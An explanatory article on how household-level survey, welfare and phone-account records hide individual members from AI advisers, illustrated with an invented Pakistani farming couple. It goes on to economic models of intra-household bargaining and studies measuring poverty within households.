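# How household-level data hide the people an AI adviser serves

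## Households, heads and users: who is who in a household record

In household-level data, one record stands for all the people who live together and share food or a budget. Most surveys of living standards and many welfare registers are organised this way. Phone and app accounts often are too in practice, since a whole family may use one number. AI systems that select who should receive aid, or that give advice on farming, money and health, are trained on such records and use them as input. Their data unit (what one record stands for) is then a household or an account, but the people affected by the results are individuals who may know, want and receive different things.

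Rashid and Nasreen, an invented couple, farm two acres in Pakistan. Rashid registered their only phone in his own name. When a survey enumerator visited, he answered the questions, including those about the six goats, which Nasreen feeds, waters and milks. A farm advice service later trains a chatbot on that survey and enrols the family through the phone number. When Rashid leaves the phone at home, Nasreen sends the chatbot a voice message asking why a goat has stopped eating. The chatbot's file for the number describes a man of 44 with eight years of school, two acres of wheat and six goats. It sends Nasreen, who never went to school, a page of text that recommends selling two animals before fodder prices rise.

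| Role | Meaning | In this family |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | The person who answers the survey questions | Rashid |
| Account holder | The person whose name is on the phone number, app account or benefit | Rashid |
| User | The person who is in fact listening, reading or typing | Nasreen, that afternoon |
| Decision maker | The member or members whose choice settles a given matter | Nasreen on feed and care, Rashid on sales |
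| Beneficiary | A person whose welfare the system's makers want to improve | Rashid, Nasreen and their children |

The chatbot has one line of data for all five roles, but the people who fill those roles change. Rashid is the user again by evening, and who decides depends on whether the matter is a sick goat or a sale. Finding the "real" person behind the line would therefore not fix it.

### Why offices count households

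The United Nations' *Principles and Recommendations for Population and Housing Censuses* (2025), the current international standard, defines a household as a person living alone or a group living together who jointly provide themselves with food and other essentials. Members may pool their money, and they need not be related. Statisticians call this the housekeeping concept. Some countries instead use the dwelling concept, which treats everyone in one dwelling as one household. Most countries that build their census from administrative registers do this, because a register can show who lives at an address but rarely who cooks with whom. If Rashid's brother lived in the back room and kept his own kitchen, the house would contain two households under the housekeeping concept and one under the dwelling concept.

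The primary unit of a census is the person. Enumerators go through households because that makes the fieldwork efficient and leaves fewer people out. The census list then becomes the sampling frame from which later surveys draw their samples. Published files typically keep one table of persons and another of households. Much of the merging of individuals into households happens after the census, in questionnaires that record spending and possessions only once per household.

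Welfare agencies must decide whose money to count. *What is a cash assistance unit?*, a rule in the US state of Washington's Administrative Code, defines the unit as the people who live together and whose income or resources the department counts when it sets a benefit. For food benefits, the unit depends on who normally buys and prepares food together. The state agency's manual, Washington DSHS's *Assistance Units*, gives the example of Art and Larry, who take turns buying the salt, pepper and spices they both use but do not normally buy and prepare food together, so they are two units.

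### How a household gets its head

A household record has to show how the members are related. The usual method is to name one member and describe everyone else as that person's wife, son, mother or lodger. Traditionally, this was the household head, on the assumption that one person holds the main authority in a family and usually earns most of its income.

Current United Nations guidance still records household members by their relationship to one person, but drops most of the assumption behind that method. It calls this person the "household reference person", though countries may still say "head" if they use the label only to work out relationships. In a married couple, either spouse can be the reference person. If several generations live together, the guidance prefers a spouse from the middle generation, because this makes more of the family ties explicit. If there is no married couple,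 the order of preference is either partner of a cohabiting couple, then a lone parent, then any adult the others select. The guidance advises against automatically choosing the oldest member or the top earner. It also warns that enumerators, and even respondents, may assume that a woman cannot head a household that includes an adult man.

Countries use different rules to choose a household's head or reference person. INSEE's *Reference person of the household* sets out a fixed order of precedence for France. Economically active people with a spouse come first, and age breaks ties, so in a couple where both work, the older one becomes the reference person. South Africa's 2001 census instructions, reproduced in the data archive IPUMS International's *Information for persons in the household*, allowed the head to be the main decision maker, the person who owned or rented the dwelling, or the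 main breadwinner. If two people decided equally, the older was to be head. According to PRB's demographic explainer *What is a household*, the 1960 and 1970 US censuses allowed only the husband to be head of a married couple's household. From 1980, the form instead had a "Person 1", a member in whose name the family owned or rented the home.

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program lets any capable adult answer the household questionnaire and lets that respondent define who the head is. A Nutrition International manual gives an almost circular description, in which members of a household acknowledge the same head, and the head is the resident whom the others acknowledge as primary decision maker. Neither part of that description fits a couple who make decisions together very well.

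The World Bank blog post *It is time to stop asking who is the household head* argues for dropping the term from questionnaires. Surveys almost never define it, yet analysts use it to compare men with women. In the post's example, two graduate students, a woman and a more junior man, shared lodgings during fieldwork, and when census enumerators came, the man declared himself head. The post recommends using a neutral reference person instead and, if a researcher wants to know who makes decisions, asking that directly.

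*The Debate about Headship in Poverty and Gender Studies*, a post from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, offers a reasonable reply. In many societies people know who the head is and agree about it, and a large polygamous household is easier to map around the person to whom most members have a direct link. But the post concedes that the acknowledged head may not be the main earner, the decision maker or the best-informed member. For anyone building an AI adviser, that concession matters more than the dispute, because both sides accept that the head's name on a record is poor evidence of who decides.

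### What "aligned with the household" leaves open

A principal is a person on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, should act. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents that work for different people or organisations, adds that the agent must also be accountable to its principal. Principals and beneficiaries can easily be different. Rashid and Nasreen's youngest child benefits from good advice about milk but gives the chatbot no instructions. A ministry that pays for the service may be a principal even though it is not a beneficiary.

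In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses "principal" more broadly, to cover users, designers, companies and the people a system affects. The standard definition of AI alignment is that a system should act in accordance with human intentions or values, and LaCroix objects that it does not specify whose. LaCroix argues that a system can perform well and be transparent but still be misaligned because it pursues one group's goals at another's expense.

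Saying that an adviser follows the household's values doesn't settle whose values count. Suppose selling two goats is worth 20,000 rupees to Rashid, who needs fertiliser, and costs Nasreen 12,000 rupees in milk money that she controls. An adviser that adds up gains and losses recommends the sale, as does one that defers to whoever usually decides on sales. An adviser that lets either spouse refuse recommends keeping the goats, as does one that protects whichever spouse has less money of their own. The makers of all four could describe their product as aligned with the household, and no fact about the goats would prove any of them wrong. The claim becomes definite only when somebody names the member who counts, states the rule for combining the members' interests (economists often write such a rule with bargaining weights, one for each member), or shows that the members want the same thing.

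A shared phone makes this harder than the situation *MPAC* addresses, where each principal has at least one agent of their own. Rashid and Nasreen share one agent. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) covers shared agents and requires the agent to track who is speaking and what each user wants "rather than collapse all inputs into one principal". A chatbot that knows only a phone number cannot do that, because it has no sign that two people use the phone.

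### Where the mismatch enters an AI system

The merging of roles can reach a system through its training labels, its input features and the account through which it delivers advice.

A training label is the answer that a model learns to predict. For a model that finds poor people, the label usually starts from household spending. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring poverty within the household* explains that analysts divide total spending by the number of members and compare the result with a poverty line, so they classify either everyone in the house as poor or nobody. Global statistics also start from household data. According to *Measuring Global Inequality* (Jolliffe, Lakner and colleagues, 2025), statisticians measure consumption and income per household but report inequality per person, by assuming that members divide everything equally and use nothing in common. A model could predict such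 labels perfectly and contain no information about whether Nasreen eats less than Rashid. Testing it on fresh data would not expose the problem, because the test labels also describe households. Similarly, if developers score an adviser on total farm income, advice that raises the total by moving money from Nasreen to Rashid counts as a success.

Input features are the facts a model uses to make its prediction. Many welfare programmes use a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's poverty from easily observed traits such as its assets and the head's schooling. United Nations census guidance has countries record possessions such as radios, televisions and laptops by household rather than by owner. Separate United Nations guidelines on asset ownership argue for asking each person about their own property, but they note that many countries routinely ask the head or another member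 about everyone's. Survey researchers have measured the errors this practice causes. The head's schooling is even less reliable, because current census guidance allows either spouse to be the reference person. This family could be entered with eight years of school or with none, and its estimated poverty could change although nothing in the house had. Other systems use call detail records, a phone operator's logs of who called or texted whom, when and from where, without the content. These records are organised by phone number, so Nasreen's and Rashid's calls form a single history.

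Who holds the account matters most to an adviser that talks to people. *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* (Hussain, 2026) cites figures from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, showing that 28% of women who use mobile internet in Pakistan own no internet-enabled phone, compared with 4% of men who use it. Among these women users, 94% of those with their own device go online every day, compared with 48% of those without one. A warning about tomorrow's frost may therefore reach a woman who has no phone of her own a day late, or reach only the phone's owner.

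Pakistan is an extreme case. Across low- and middle-income countries, women are 7% less likely than men to own a mobile phone, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026*, and in Latin America and the Caribbean the gap is 0%. Most people who use mobile internet do so on their own phone, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, but women in India, Pakistan and Ethiopia rely on other people's phones much more often than men there do. GSMA's *Closing the digital divide for refugee women* reports that refugee women are more likely than men to have a SIM card in someone else's name, so even a woman with her own phone can appear in the operator's records under another person's name, such as her brother's.

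Mistaken identity does more harm when the system can act as well as advise. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one user, includes among its open questions which principal an assistant represents and whether an approval is valid for that principal. If Nasreen taps "yes" to a suggestion and the chatbot lists two goats for sale, the approval is recorded under Rashid's account although he did not give it.

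### The case for keeping the household as the unit

None of this makes household records a mistake. Much of what people consume at home they consume together. Bose-Duker, Gaddis and colleagues, in *Measuring individual poverty within households*, give the example of two people who each spend $500 on shelter that they can fully share: each of them enjoys $1,000 worth. Jolliffe and colleagues put this into a formula. If a household of n people spends X in total, and a share p of that goes on private goods such as food, then each member's consumption is

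p × X/n + (1 − p) × X.

They estimate p, the share of household spending that goes on private goods, at 0.73 for the world, 0.60 for high-income countries and 0.81 for low-income ones. With p at 0.81, four people who spend $16 a day between them each consume $3.24 of private goods and $3.04 of shared ones. That makes $6.28 a head, where simple division gives $4, and nearly half of it comes from things that all four use at once. A record that assigned each dollar to only one person would badly understate what each of them consumes.

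The estimates are rough, since Jolliffe and colleagues assume that all food and half of everything else is private. How much people share also varies by country. Research that IZA World of Labor summarises found modest sharing in Bangladesh and considerably more in Mexico. The formula also assumes that household members split the private part equally, which can't be checked from a household total. Sharing is a good argument for treating the household as the unit when the question is about a roof or a well, but a much weaker one when the question is how members divide food such as meat.

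Cost is the other serious argument for household-level data. A family can say what it spent on a bottle of milk, but Bose-Duker and colleagues doubt that observation or individual diaries could feasibly show how much each member drank. Even interviews get expensive, because talking to several members of a household often takes several visits, according to a World Bank post on choosing respondents. A statistical office with a fixed budget could well have to accept a smaller sample or a shorter questionnaire to collect individual consumption data.

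Measuring what each person consumes is expensive, but recording who answered the survey, whose name the phone is registered under and who looks after the goats costs little more. A household roster already lists each member, so an enumerator could record the respondent's line number in one extra column, and a chatbot could ask who is speaking.

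## Theory: what a household's choices reveal about its members

A record of household totals still shows what the family chose to buy, at what prices and out of what income. Economists have tried since the 1950s to learn about a family's members from such choices. How much they can learn depends on how they assume the members make decisions. Their models fall into four groups, which differ most clearly in what they predict when income shifts from one family member to another. Suppose a yearly payment of 20,000 rupees has always gone to Rashid, the husband in the invented couple, and now goes to Nasreen instead, leaving the household's total income unchanged. Does the family buy anything different?

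### The unitary model: one purse, one set of tastes

The unitary model assumes that a household chooses as if it were one person, so its purchases depend on prices and total income, regardless of which member receives the income. Economists call this income pooling. Lundberg and Pollak (1996), in *Bargaining and Distribution in Marriage*, describe the unitary model as the standard economic model of the family, but at odds with evidence that husbands' and wives' incomes have different effects. Chiappori (2019), in *Measuring Intra-household Inequality*, reports that tests generally reject the model for couples but not for people who live alone.

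The model needs a reason why two people would act as one. In 1956, Paul Samuelson recognized that a family whose members have different tastes has no obvious taste of its own, which he called the "Dr. Jekyll and Mrs. Jekyll" problem (Pollak 2005, *Bargaining Power in Marriage*). To solve it, he assumed that the members share a formula that scores every outcome by how well off it leaves each of them, and that they move money among themselves to make the score as high as possible. The formula has to stay fixed, because if a member's importance in it changes with prices or with who earns what, the family's purchases no longer follow the rules that hold for one person (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss 2010, *The Economics of the Family*).

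Gary Becker objected that Samuelson never explained how the members come to agree on the formula. Under Becker's own "rotten kid" theorem of 1974, they don't have to agree. The household needs only a head who cares about the others and has enough money to give some to each of them. (The "kid" can be an adult with a low income.) Say Rashid earns 100 and Nasreen 20, and Rashid wants her to have a third of the family's total. He gives her 20, so she has 40. If he earned 10 less and she earned 10 more, he would give her 10 instead of 20, and she would still have 40. If Nasreen can do something that costs her 6 and earns Rashid 21, she will do it even if she is entirely selfish, because the total rises to 135 and her third to 45.

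The result is fragile. It stops holding once Nasreen's own income passes the amount Rashid wants her to have, because he has no gift left to cut. It can also fail when members care about what they do as well as what they consume. Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, gives the case of a child who enjoys spending more when she has free time. She can take too much time off, which lowers the family's income but draws a larger gift from her parent. Bergstrom found that the theorem holds in general only if each member's utility (a number for how well off that member is) can take the form

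u_i = A(a) × x_i + B_i(a).

Here x_i is what member i spends on consumption and a is the list of everyone's activities. B_i can differ between members, but A must be the same for all of them. One more rupee then adds the same utility whoever spends it, and the sum of everyone's utilities depends on the family's total income but not on how the head divides it. A selfish member can gain only by making that sum larger. The condition fails if a day off makes money more enjoyable for one member but not for the others. Economists call this condition transferable utility. Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, had already shown by examples that the theorem is false without it.

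### Nash bargaining: what each spouse could fall back on

Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown in 1980, and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney in 1981, modelled marriage as a negotiation between two people with separate interests. They used a solution that the mathematician John Nash had proposed for bargaining in general. Each spouse has a threat point, T, which is how well off that spouse would be if they reached no agreement. The couple choose the affordable outcome that maximises

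(U_a − T_a) × (U_b − T_b),

the product of what each gains over their threat point.

Suppose utility equals money and the couple has 100 to divide. If Rashid could get 30 without an agreement and Nasreen could get 20, cooperation creates a surplus of 50. They split it equally, so he ends up with 55 and she ends up with 45. If 10 of his fallback income moves to her, his threat point falls to 20 and hers rises to 30, so he ends up with 45 and she ends up with 55. A payment redirected to Nasreen therefore makes her better off at Rashid's expense, provided it improves her threat point.

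In bargaining models of marriage, whether paying one spouse instead of the other changes a couple's choices depends on what happens when they disagree. In the original models, they divorce. Robert Pollak doubts that divorce is a credible threat in an argument about dinner, or in a society where it is rare. England and Wales had fewer than 1,000 divorces a year until the First World War, in a population of about 36 million by 1911. In the "separate spheres" model that Shelly Lundberg and Pollak proposed in 1993, the couple stay married but stop cooperating, and each looks after only the things that custom makes their responsibility. The two models can predict different effects from the same policy. Suppose a government starts paying child benefit to mothers instead of fathers, in a country where mothers would receive it after a divorce anyway. The mother's position after divorce is unchanged,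 but her position in an uncooperative marriage improves, so only the separate spheres model predicts that the policy will change the couple's choices.

Pollak also warns against inferring bargaining power from earnings, because it depends on the wage a spouse could command at the threat point. A wife who does no paid work while married might take a job after a divorce, so her power depends on her potential wage even though her recorded earnings are zero. A husband who earns a lot only because he works long hours gains no extra power from those hours. For work at home, too, power depends on skill rather than hours. Nasreen's skill with goats would strengthen her position, yet a survey that lists cash earnings by person would record hers as zero.

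Nash's formula adds little without a specific assumption about the threat point. Browning and colleagues cite a proof that any efficient outcome is the Nash solution for some choice of threat points.

### The collective model: a weighted sum

Pierre-André Chiappori's collective model, first published in 1988, keeps only the assumption that the household wastes nothing. Whatever the couple choose, no other affordable choice would have suited both of them better, a condition economists call Pareto efficiency. They may reach that point by negotiation, by custom or because one of them always gives in. A household that meets the condition behaves as if it solved this problem:

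maximise m·U_a + (1 − m)·U_b, subject to the household's budget.

U_a and U_b are the two members' utilities, and m, a number between 0 and 1, is the bargaining weight of member a. If a is Rashid, the household does whatever he prefers when m = 1 and whatever Nasreen prefers when m = 0. The formula describes the result of however a couple makes its decisions, without assuming that they sit down and solve it.

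The weight can change with prices, wages and total income. But these also change what the family can afford, so their effect on either spouse is hard to predict. Distribution factors are circumstances that shift the weight without affecting tastes or the budget. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2026), in *Individual-Level Inequality*, list examples from past research: divorce laws, the ratio of men to women among possible partners, and the relative wealth of the spouses' families. Each spouse's share of a given total income is another. If the payment to Nasreen lowers m, the family's purchases move towards her tastes, and she gains while Rashid loses. If m never changes, the collective model becomes the unitary one.

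The collective model doesn't specify which circumstances shift the weight, as Pollak points out, so a researcher has to decide which to try. Its central assumption, that couples make efficient decisions, may also be wrong. Spouses know each other well and deal with each other every day, so they have good reason to find arrangements that help both. Pollak accepts this for everyday matters but not for a decision such as moving to another city for one spouse's job. Moving changes the balance of power between them, and neither can promise not to use an advantage it brings. They may therefore turn down a move that could have left both better off. Cherchye and colleagues, who developed much of the collective approach, judge that departures from efficiency are typically modest.

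### Non-cooperative models: each spouse decides alone

In a non-cooperative model, each spouse controls their own money and decides how much to spend on things they both use, taking the other's contribution as given. An example adapted from Browning and colleagues shows how this can leave both worse off than they could be. Rashid and Nasreen have 60 each, and each one's utility is their private spending multiplied by the couple's total shared spending. Each puts 20 towards shared goods and keeps 40, which gives each a utility of 40 × 40 = 1,600. If both put in 30, each would have a utility of 30 × 60 = 1,800. But neither will contribute more alone, because they would pay the whole cost of the increase and share the benefit.

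Now 10 moves from Rashid to Nasreen. He cuts his contribution to 10, she raises hers to 30, and shared spending is still 40. The family buys exactly what it bought before, as in the unitary model, although they make no joint decisions. A larger transfer changes what they buy. If 30 moves instead, so that Rashid has 30 and Nasreen 90, he stops contributing and she puts in 45. Shared spending rises to 45, and his private spending falls to 30 while hers rises to 45. So unchanged purchases after a payment moved from one spouse to the other don't prove that the spouses want the same things or decide together.

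With several shared goods, there is generally at most one that both spouses pay for. Each of the others is paid for by only one spouse, and who pays for which depends on both spouses' tastes and incomes. In the separate spheres version, social norms determine who pays for which.

| Model | How the members decide | What the household buys when income moves from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary | As one person | The same as before |
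| Nash bargaining | They split the gains over what each could get without agreement | More of what B wants, if the money improves B's threat point |
| Collective | By any method that wastes nothing | More of what B wants, if the money raises B's weight |
| Non-cooperative | Each spends their own money, given what the other does | The same while both pay for a shared good; otherwise usually different |

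Household totals often can't show which model is right. In *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households*, Chiappori and Naidoo studied data in which incomes vary between families but prices do not, as in a typical one-off survey. In such data, any pattern of household purchases that fits a non-cooperative model also fits a collective one, though the reverse is not true. A family that wastes money because its members don't coordinate can therefore look like one that wastes nothing but gives its members' preferences unequal weight.

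### Different couples, identical spending

Even if the collective model is correct, working backwards from purchases to people can fail. Suppose Rashid and Nasreen have 100 to spend on two goods that everyone in the house shares, electricity (x) and piped water (y). Each unit costs 1. Their utilities are

U_a = 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln y for Rashid, and

U_b = 0.2 ln x + 0.8 ln y for Nasreen.

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. People with utilities of this form spend on each good the share of their budget given by the number in front of it. Rashid alone would therefore spend 80 on electricity, and Nasreen alone would spend 20. If Rashid's weight is 0.7, the household maximises

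0.7 × U_a + 0.3 × U_b = 0.62 ln x + 0.38 ln y,

so it spends 62 on electricity and 38 on water. Many other households would do the same:

| Household | A's taste for electricity | B's taste for electricity | A's weight | Spending on electricity | Spending if weights were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid (A) and Nasreen (B) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 62 | 50 |
| The same tastes and weights, with the spouses swapped | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 62 | 50 |
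| A couple with equal power | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 62 | 62 |
| One person living alone | 0.62 | none | 1 | 62 | 62 |

Someone who sees only the bills can't tell whether the husband or the wife has more power, or whether either does. Affection makes this even harder to tell. Suppose Rashid's weight is only 0.6, but Nasreen counts his utility at five-sixths of her own when she judges what is good for her. The total weight on his tastes is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 5/6, or about 0.93, against 0.4 on hers. That is again 70% to 30%, so the household again spends 62.

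Economists call this the identification problem. Unlike ordinary statistical error, it does not shrink as the sample grows. The household in the first row spends 62% of its budget on electricity at any price and any income, as long as the weight stays at 0.7. With a million such bills, an economist could estimate the 0.62 very precisely but would learn nothing more about the 0.8, the 0.2 or the 0.7. Browning and colleagues, in a later chapter of *The Economics of the Family*, prove more generally that when weights are constant, infinitely many pairs of individual tastes produce the same household purchases. They call it ironic that the unitary model, which economists adopted for convenience, is the case in which nobody can recover how well off each member is.

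An AI adviser fitted to household spending therefore learns a mixture of the members' tastes and their power. For next month's budget, it would recommend spending 62 on electricity, because it treats that amount as the family's preference. Weighting Rashid and Nasreen equally would give 50, while Rashid alone would choose 80 and Nasreen alone 20. Spending 62 instead of 50 hurts Nasreen more than it helps Rashid. At 62, Rashid is as well off as if he had 93 to spend entirely as he liked, and Nasreen as if she had 69. At 50, both are as well off as if they each had 82 to spend that way.

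The figure 62 accurately predicts what the household buys only while the weight stays at 0.7. If Nasreen begins to receive her own income and the weight falls to 0.5, the family will move to 50 and 50 on its own. An adviser trained on the old bills would then warn the couple that they were spending too much on water.

### Learning from purchases and learning from messages

An adviser that talks to people can also learn from what they ask. A message usually reflects whoever typed or spoke it, while a purchase reflects both spouses in proportion to their power over that decision.

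Suppose a chatbot infers a taste for electricity from each message and averages these estimates for each phone number. If Rashid sends nine messages in ten, the average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the chatbot recommends spending 74 on electricity. If Nasreen sends nine in ten, it recommends 26. In both cases, it weights the members by how many messages they send, which may not match their say over money. A wife who borrows her husband's phone for ten minutes a day may send few of the messages even if she decides half of what the family buys, while a teenager with no income may send most of them.

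Combining purchases and messages wouldn't necessarily correct the bias. If Rashid controls both the money and the phone, both sources over-represent his preferences, and their agreement could look like confirmation. Messages do have the advantage that a system can label them by speaker as they arrive, whereas nobody can divide last month's electricity bill by person. The labels would still need care, because Rashid might type a question for Nasreen. A question about a sick goat is also evidence of a problem more than of a preference.

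### When treating the household as one does no harm

The simplest harmless case is a person who lives alone. Another is a family whose members want the same thing. If Rashid and Nasreen both had a taste of 0.8 for electricity, the household would spend 80 whatever the weights were, and advice to spend 80 would suit both.

A more general case is transferable utility, the condition behind the rotten kid theorem. Browning and colleagues show that if it holds and the couple waste nothing, both spouses want whatever makes the sum of their utilities largest and disagree only about how to divide the money. An adviser could then treat the couple as one person when recommending a crop or a water pump, but not when recommending whose account should receive the proceeds.

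Household-level data are enough for some purposes. A power company that wants to know how much electricity a village will buy needs only the 62, at least until the weights change. Some advice also helps everyone in the family. If a cheaper tariff supplies the same electricity, the family can keep everything it had and have money left over, and its members could disagree only about how to use that money.

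The unitary model fits a dictatorship perfectly. If custom gives Rashid every decision, the household spends 80 on electricity and behaves exactly like one person with his tastes. Income pooling holds, and a model trained on the purchases would pass any test of prediction. But that accuracy does not help Nasreen, who would have spent 20. A good fit to household data is therefore weak evidence that household-level advice is harmless.

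### Data that separate the members

One approach uses data on people who live alone. If single men in the district spend 80% of this budget on electricity and single women spend 20%, and marriage doesn't change tastes, we can calculate the husband's weight in a couple that spends 62%. It is (62 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.7. This separates power from taste, but it doesn't settle whether an adviser ought to use the weight. Cherchye and colleagues describe a fuller version of this method, which also estimates how far couples share each good. The method depends on the assumption about marriage, which researchers can relax but not drop. It is also harder to use in many poor countries because few people there live alone, according to IZA World of Labor.

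The alternative is to study couples directly, using data on goods that only one member consumes and on something that shifts power but not tastes. *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2005) treats the general problem of recovering members' preferences from what a group buys. To extend the example, suppose each spouse has a taste of 0.1 for their own clothes, with the other 0.9 divided between electricity and water in the same proportions as before. If Rashid's weight is 0.7, the household spends 7 on his clothes, 3 on hers and 55.80 on electricity. These figures alone aren't enough to identify his weight, since the household could spend 7 on his clothes because he has a lot of power or because he is very fond of clothes.

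Then a new divorce law strengthens Nasreen's position. With the same budget and prices, the family now spends 5 on his clothes, 5 on hers and 45 on electricity. Tastes haven't changed, so spending on his clothes must have fallen in the same proportion as his weight, to 5/7 of what it was. Spending on hers must have risen in proportion to her weight, to 5/3. Only one pair of weights satisfies both conditions: his was 0.7 and is now 0.5. The two electricity figures then give the remaining tastes:

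0.7a + 0.3b = 55.8 and 0.5a + 0.5b = 45, so a = 72 and b = 18.

Rashid would spend 72 on electricity and Nasreen 18. Both figures came from household purchases, but calculating them also required knowing which clothes belonged to whom and that the law had changed.

*Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) analyses what researchers can test and recover in the collective model. Browning and colleagues show that when all goods are private and prices are constant, one distribution factor and one good recorded separately for each person are enough to trace how the division of money changes. Researchers can do almost as much with a distribution factor and only household totals for at least three goods, but they can't tell which spouse is which. Browning and colleagues consider this second method less reliable because it depends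 on small interactions in the data that are hard to measure. Both methods recover changes in each member's share but not its starting level, so researchers can judge who gains from a reform but can't count who falls below a poverty line.

Working hours can be used in the same way as clothes, because each person's free time is their own. If Nasreen's wage rises and Rashid then works fewer hours, the explanation in models of this tradition is that he is receiving a larger share of the family's money. This method requires a wage for each spouse, and spouses who work their family's own land may not earn one.

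Finding a clean distribution factor is often the hardest part. A job for Nasreen would raise her weight, but it might also make her need bus fares and different clothes, and then researchers again couldn't tell whether a change in purchases came from her power or her needs. A change in the divorce law is cleaner, but it affects every couple at once, so researchers have to rule out other changes in the same year.

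Even person-level spending needs careful reading. *Diamonds in the Rough?* (Bose-Duker, Gaddis and colleagues, 2021) compares what ideal and real surveys would record for an invented family of three that spends $2,020 a year. The ideal survey shows $820 for the man, $675 for the woman and $525 for the child, so the woman and child fall below the poverty line of $694 a year and the man does not. A traditional survey records only the total, and dividing it by three gives $673 each, which puts all three below the line. Many newer surveys also record clothing by person, which for this family is $50 for the man, $75 for the woman and $25 for the child.

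The man gets the largest share even though the most is spent on the woman's clothes, so an adviser that judged shares from the three clothing figures alone would get the order of the two adults wrong. Researchers instead compare how spending on each person's clothes changes between poorer and richer households. If they assume that tastes for clothes are similar in specific ways across people or types of household, they can use existing surveys to estimate each member's resource share, the fraction of household spending that member consumes.

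## Observational studies: what household totals hide

Household totals can give the right poverty rate while putting half the people in the wrong category. Suppose the poverty line is 100 a day and there are two families of four. Members of the first consume 150, 130, 90 and 70, an average of 110. Members of the second consume 130, 110, 70 and 50, an average of 90. A statistician who has only the household totals would count nobody in the first family as poor and everybody in the second, for a total of four. The true total is also four, but two of the poor people are in each family.

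Assuming that households divide resources equally can hide inequality but never exaggerate it, while the measured poverty rate can rise, fall or stay the same. Haddad and Kanbur (1990), in *How Serious Is The Neglect of Intra-Household Inequality?*, provided an early estimate of these errors by comparing what individual family members in the Philippines ate with what household averages implied. Ignoring differences inside the household made measured levels of inequality and poverty wrong by 30% or more, but changed the pattern across social and economic groups much less. Household data might therefore be enough for a ministry that wants to know which groups are poorest, but not for an adviser that has to know whether a particular woman eats enough.

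### Undernourished people in households that are not poor

*Sharing the Pie* (Brown, Calvi and Penglase, 2021) uses a survey of 6,500 households in Bangladesh, conducted in 2011–12 and again in 2015. Enumerators weighed and measured every household member. They also asked the woman in charge of cooking what went into each meal the previous day and what share each person ate.

In 2015, 27% of people aged 15 and over were underweight, and 36% of children under six were stunted (much too short for their age). About 17% of the population lived in households below the World Bank's extreme poverty line, then $1.90 per person per day. Only a fifth of the undernourished adults and children lived in those households, barely more than if undernutrition were unrelated to household spending.

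Some of this pattern has little to do with how families share food, because illness also makes people thin, although excluding people who had recently lost weight through illness changed the pattern only modestly. Brown, Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Unequal Households or Communities?*, found a similar pattern across six South Asian countries. Around 70% of undernourished people lived outside the poorest fifth of households by wealth, and two-thirds lived with somebody who was not undernourished. But differences between households still accounted for more than half of the inequality in adults' nutrition.

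The food records from Bangladesh are closer to direct evidence on sharing. After adjusting for what people of each age and sex need, Brown, Calvi and Penglase attributed 46% of the inequality in calories to differences within households. The figure was 21% for the money value of food, perhaps because richer and poorer families differ more in the kinds of food they buy than in the amount. In each household, one woman reported everyone's portions. Repeat visits to a tenth of the households in 2015 produced similar answers, which suggests the reports were consistent but doesn't show they were correct.

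### Estimating resource shares from goods that only one member uses

Food made up about two-thirds of spending in the Bangladeshi sample, and the survey did not record who benefited from most of the rest. To estimate resource shares, economists therefore start with an assignable good, usually clothing, that only a known member or type of member uses.

Bose-Duker and colleagues set out the arithmetic behind the comparison of poorer and richer households. Suppose each family has one man, one woman and one child, and anyone whose personal budget doubles spends an extra 3 percentage points of it on clothes. When the household's spending doubles, so does each person's budget. If the man's resource share is 40%, his extra 3 points equal 1.2 points of the household's budget. The increase is 1 point for a woman with a third of the budget and 0.8 for a child with the remaining 27%. An economist can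 see these three increases in the survey. They add up to 3, and dividing each by 3 gives the resource shares, regardless of how much each person's clothes cost to begin with.

In symbols, with t standing for a type of member, the household's spending on that type's clothes follows

W_t = η_t × [α_t + β × ln(η_t × y / N_t)].

W_t is the fraction of the household's budget that goes on those clothes, y is total household spending and N_t is the number of members of that type, who together have the resource share η_t. Taste for clothes, α_t, can differ between men, women and children, but β, the response to a bigger personal budget, has to be the same for all of them. If we plot W_t against ln y, the slope is η_t × β. Resource shares add up to 1, so the slopes add up to β, and

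η_t = slope for type t / sum of the slopes.

An ordinary linear regression for each type of clothing is enough to calculate this. The difficulty lies in what one has to believe first.

The formula depends on the assumptions that the household wastes nothing, as in the collective model, that people of the same type get equal amounts, and that resource shares stay the same as total spending rises. If men in richer households took a larger share, spending on their clothing would respond more steeply to total spending for that reason too, and the formula would misestimate their share. Brown, Calvi and Penglase cite evidence from Italy, the Netherlands and Bangladesh that shares stay constant, but in Senegal, richer households divided their consumption less equally.

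The common β is another weak point. Men may care less about new clothes when they have more money, in which case the method understates their share. And if clothing's share of the budget barely changes between poor and rich households, all the slopes are close to zero and dividing by their sum gives unstable results. According to a World Bank post on these models, the assumptions are strong and only partly testable, and clothing is a small part of consumption. In the Bangladeshi sample, women's clothes made up about 1.3% of the budget, men's 1.1% and children's 0.8%.

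Brown, Calvi and Penglase used cereals and vegetables instead, which let them relax the assumption about tastes. A man's spending on cereals could respond to a bigger budget differently from a woman's, as long as the gap between the cereal and vegetable responses was the same for everyone. They subtracted one food's budget share from the other's and applied the slope method to the difference. Their tests never rejected this weaker assumption but did reject a common β in some specifications. The two assumptions gave nearly the same estimates. Under the weaker one, the man in a reference family of four consumed about 36% of the budget, the woman 30%, and the boy and girl 17% each. With a common β, the figures for the man and woman were 36% and 29%.

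### How close the estimates came to observed shares

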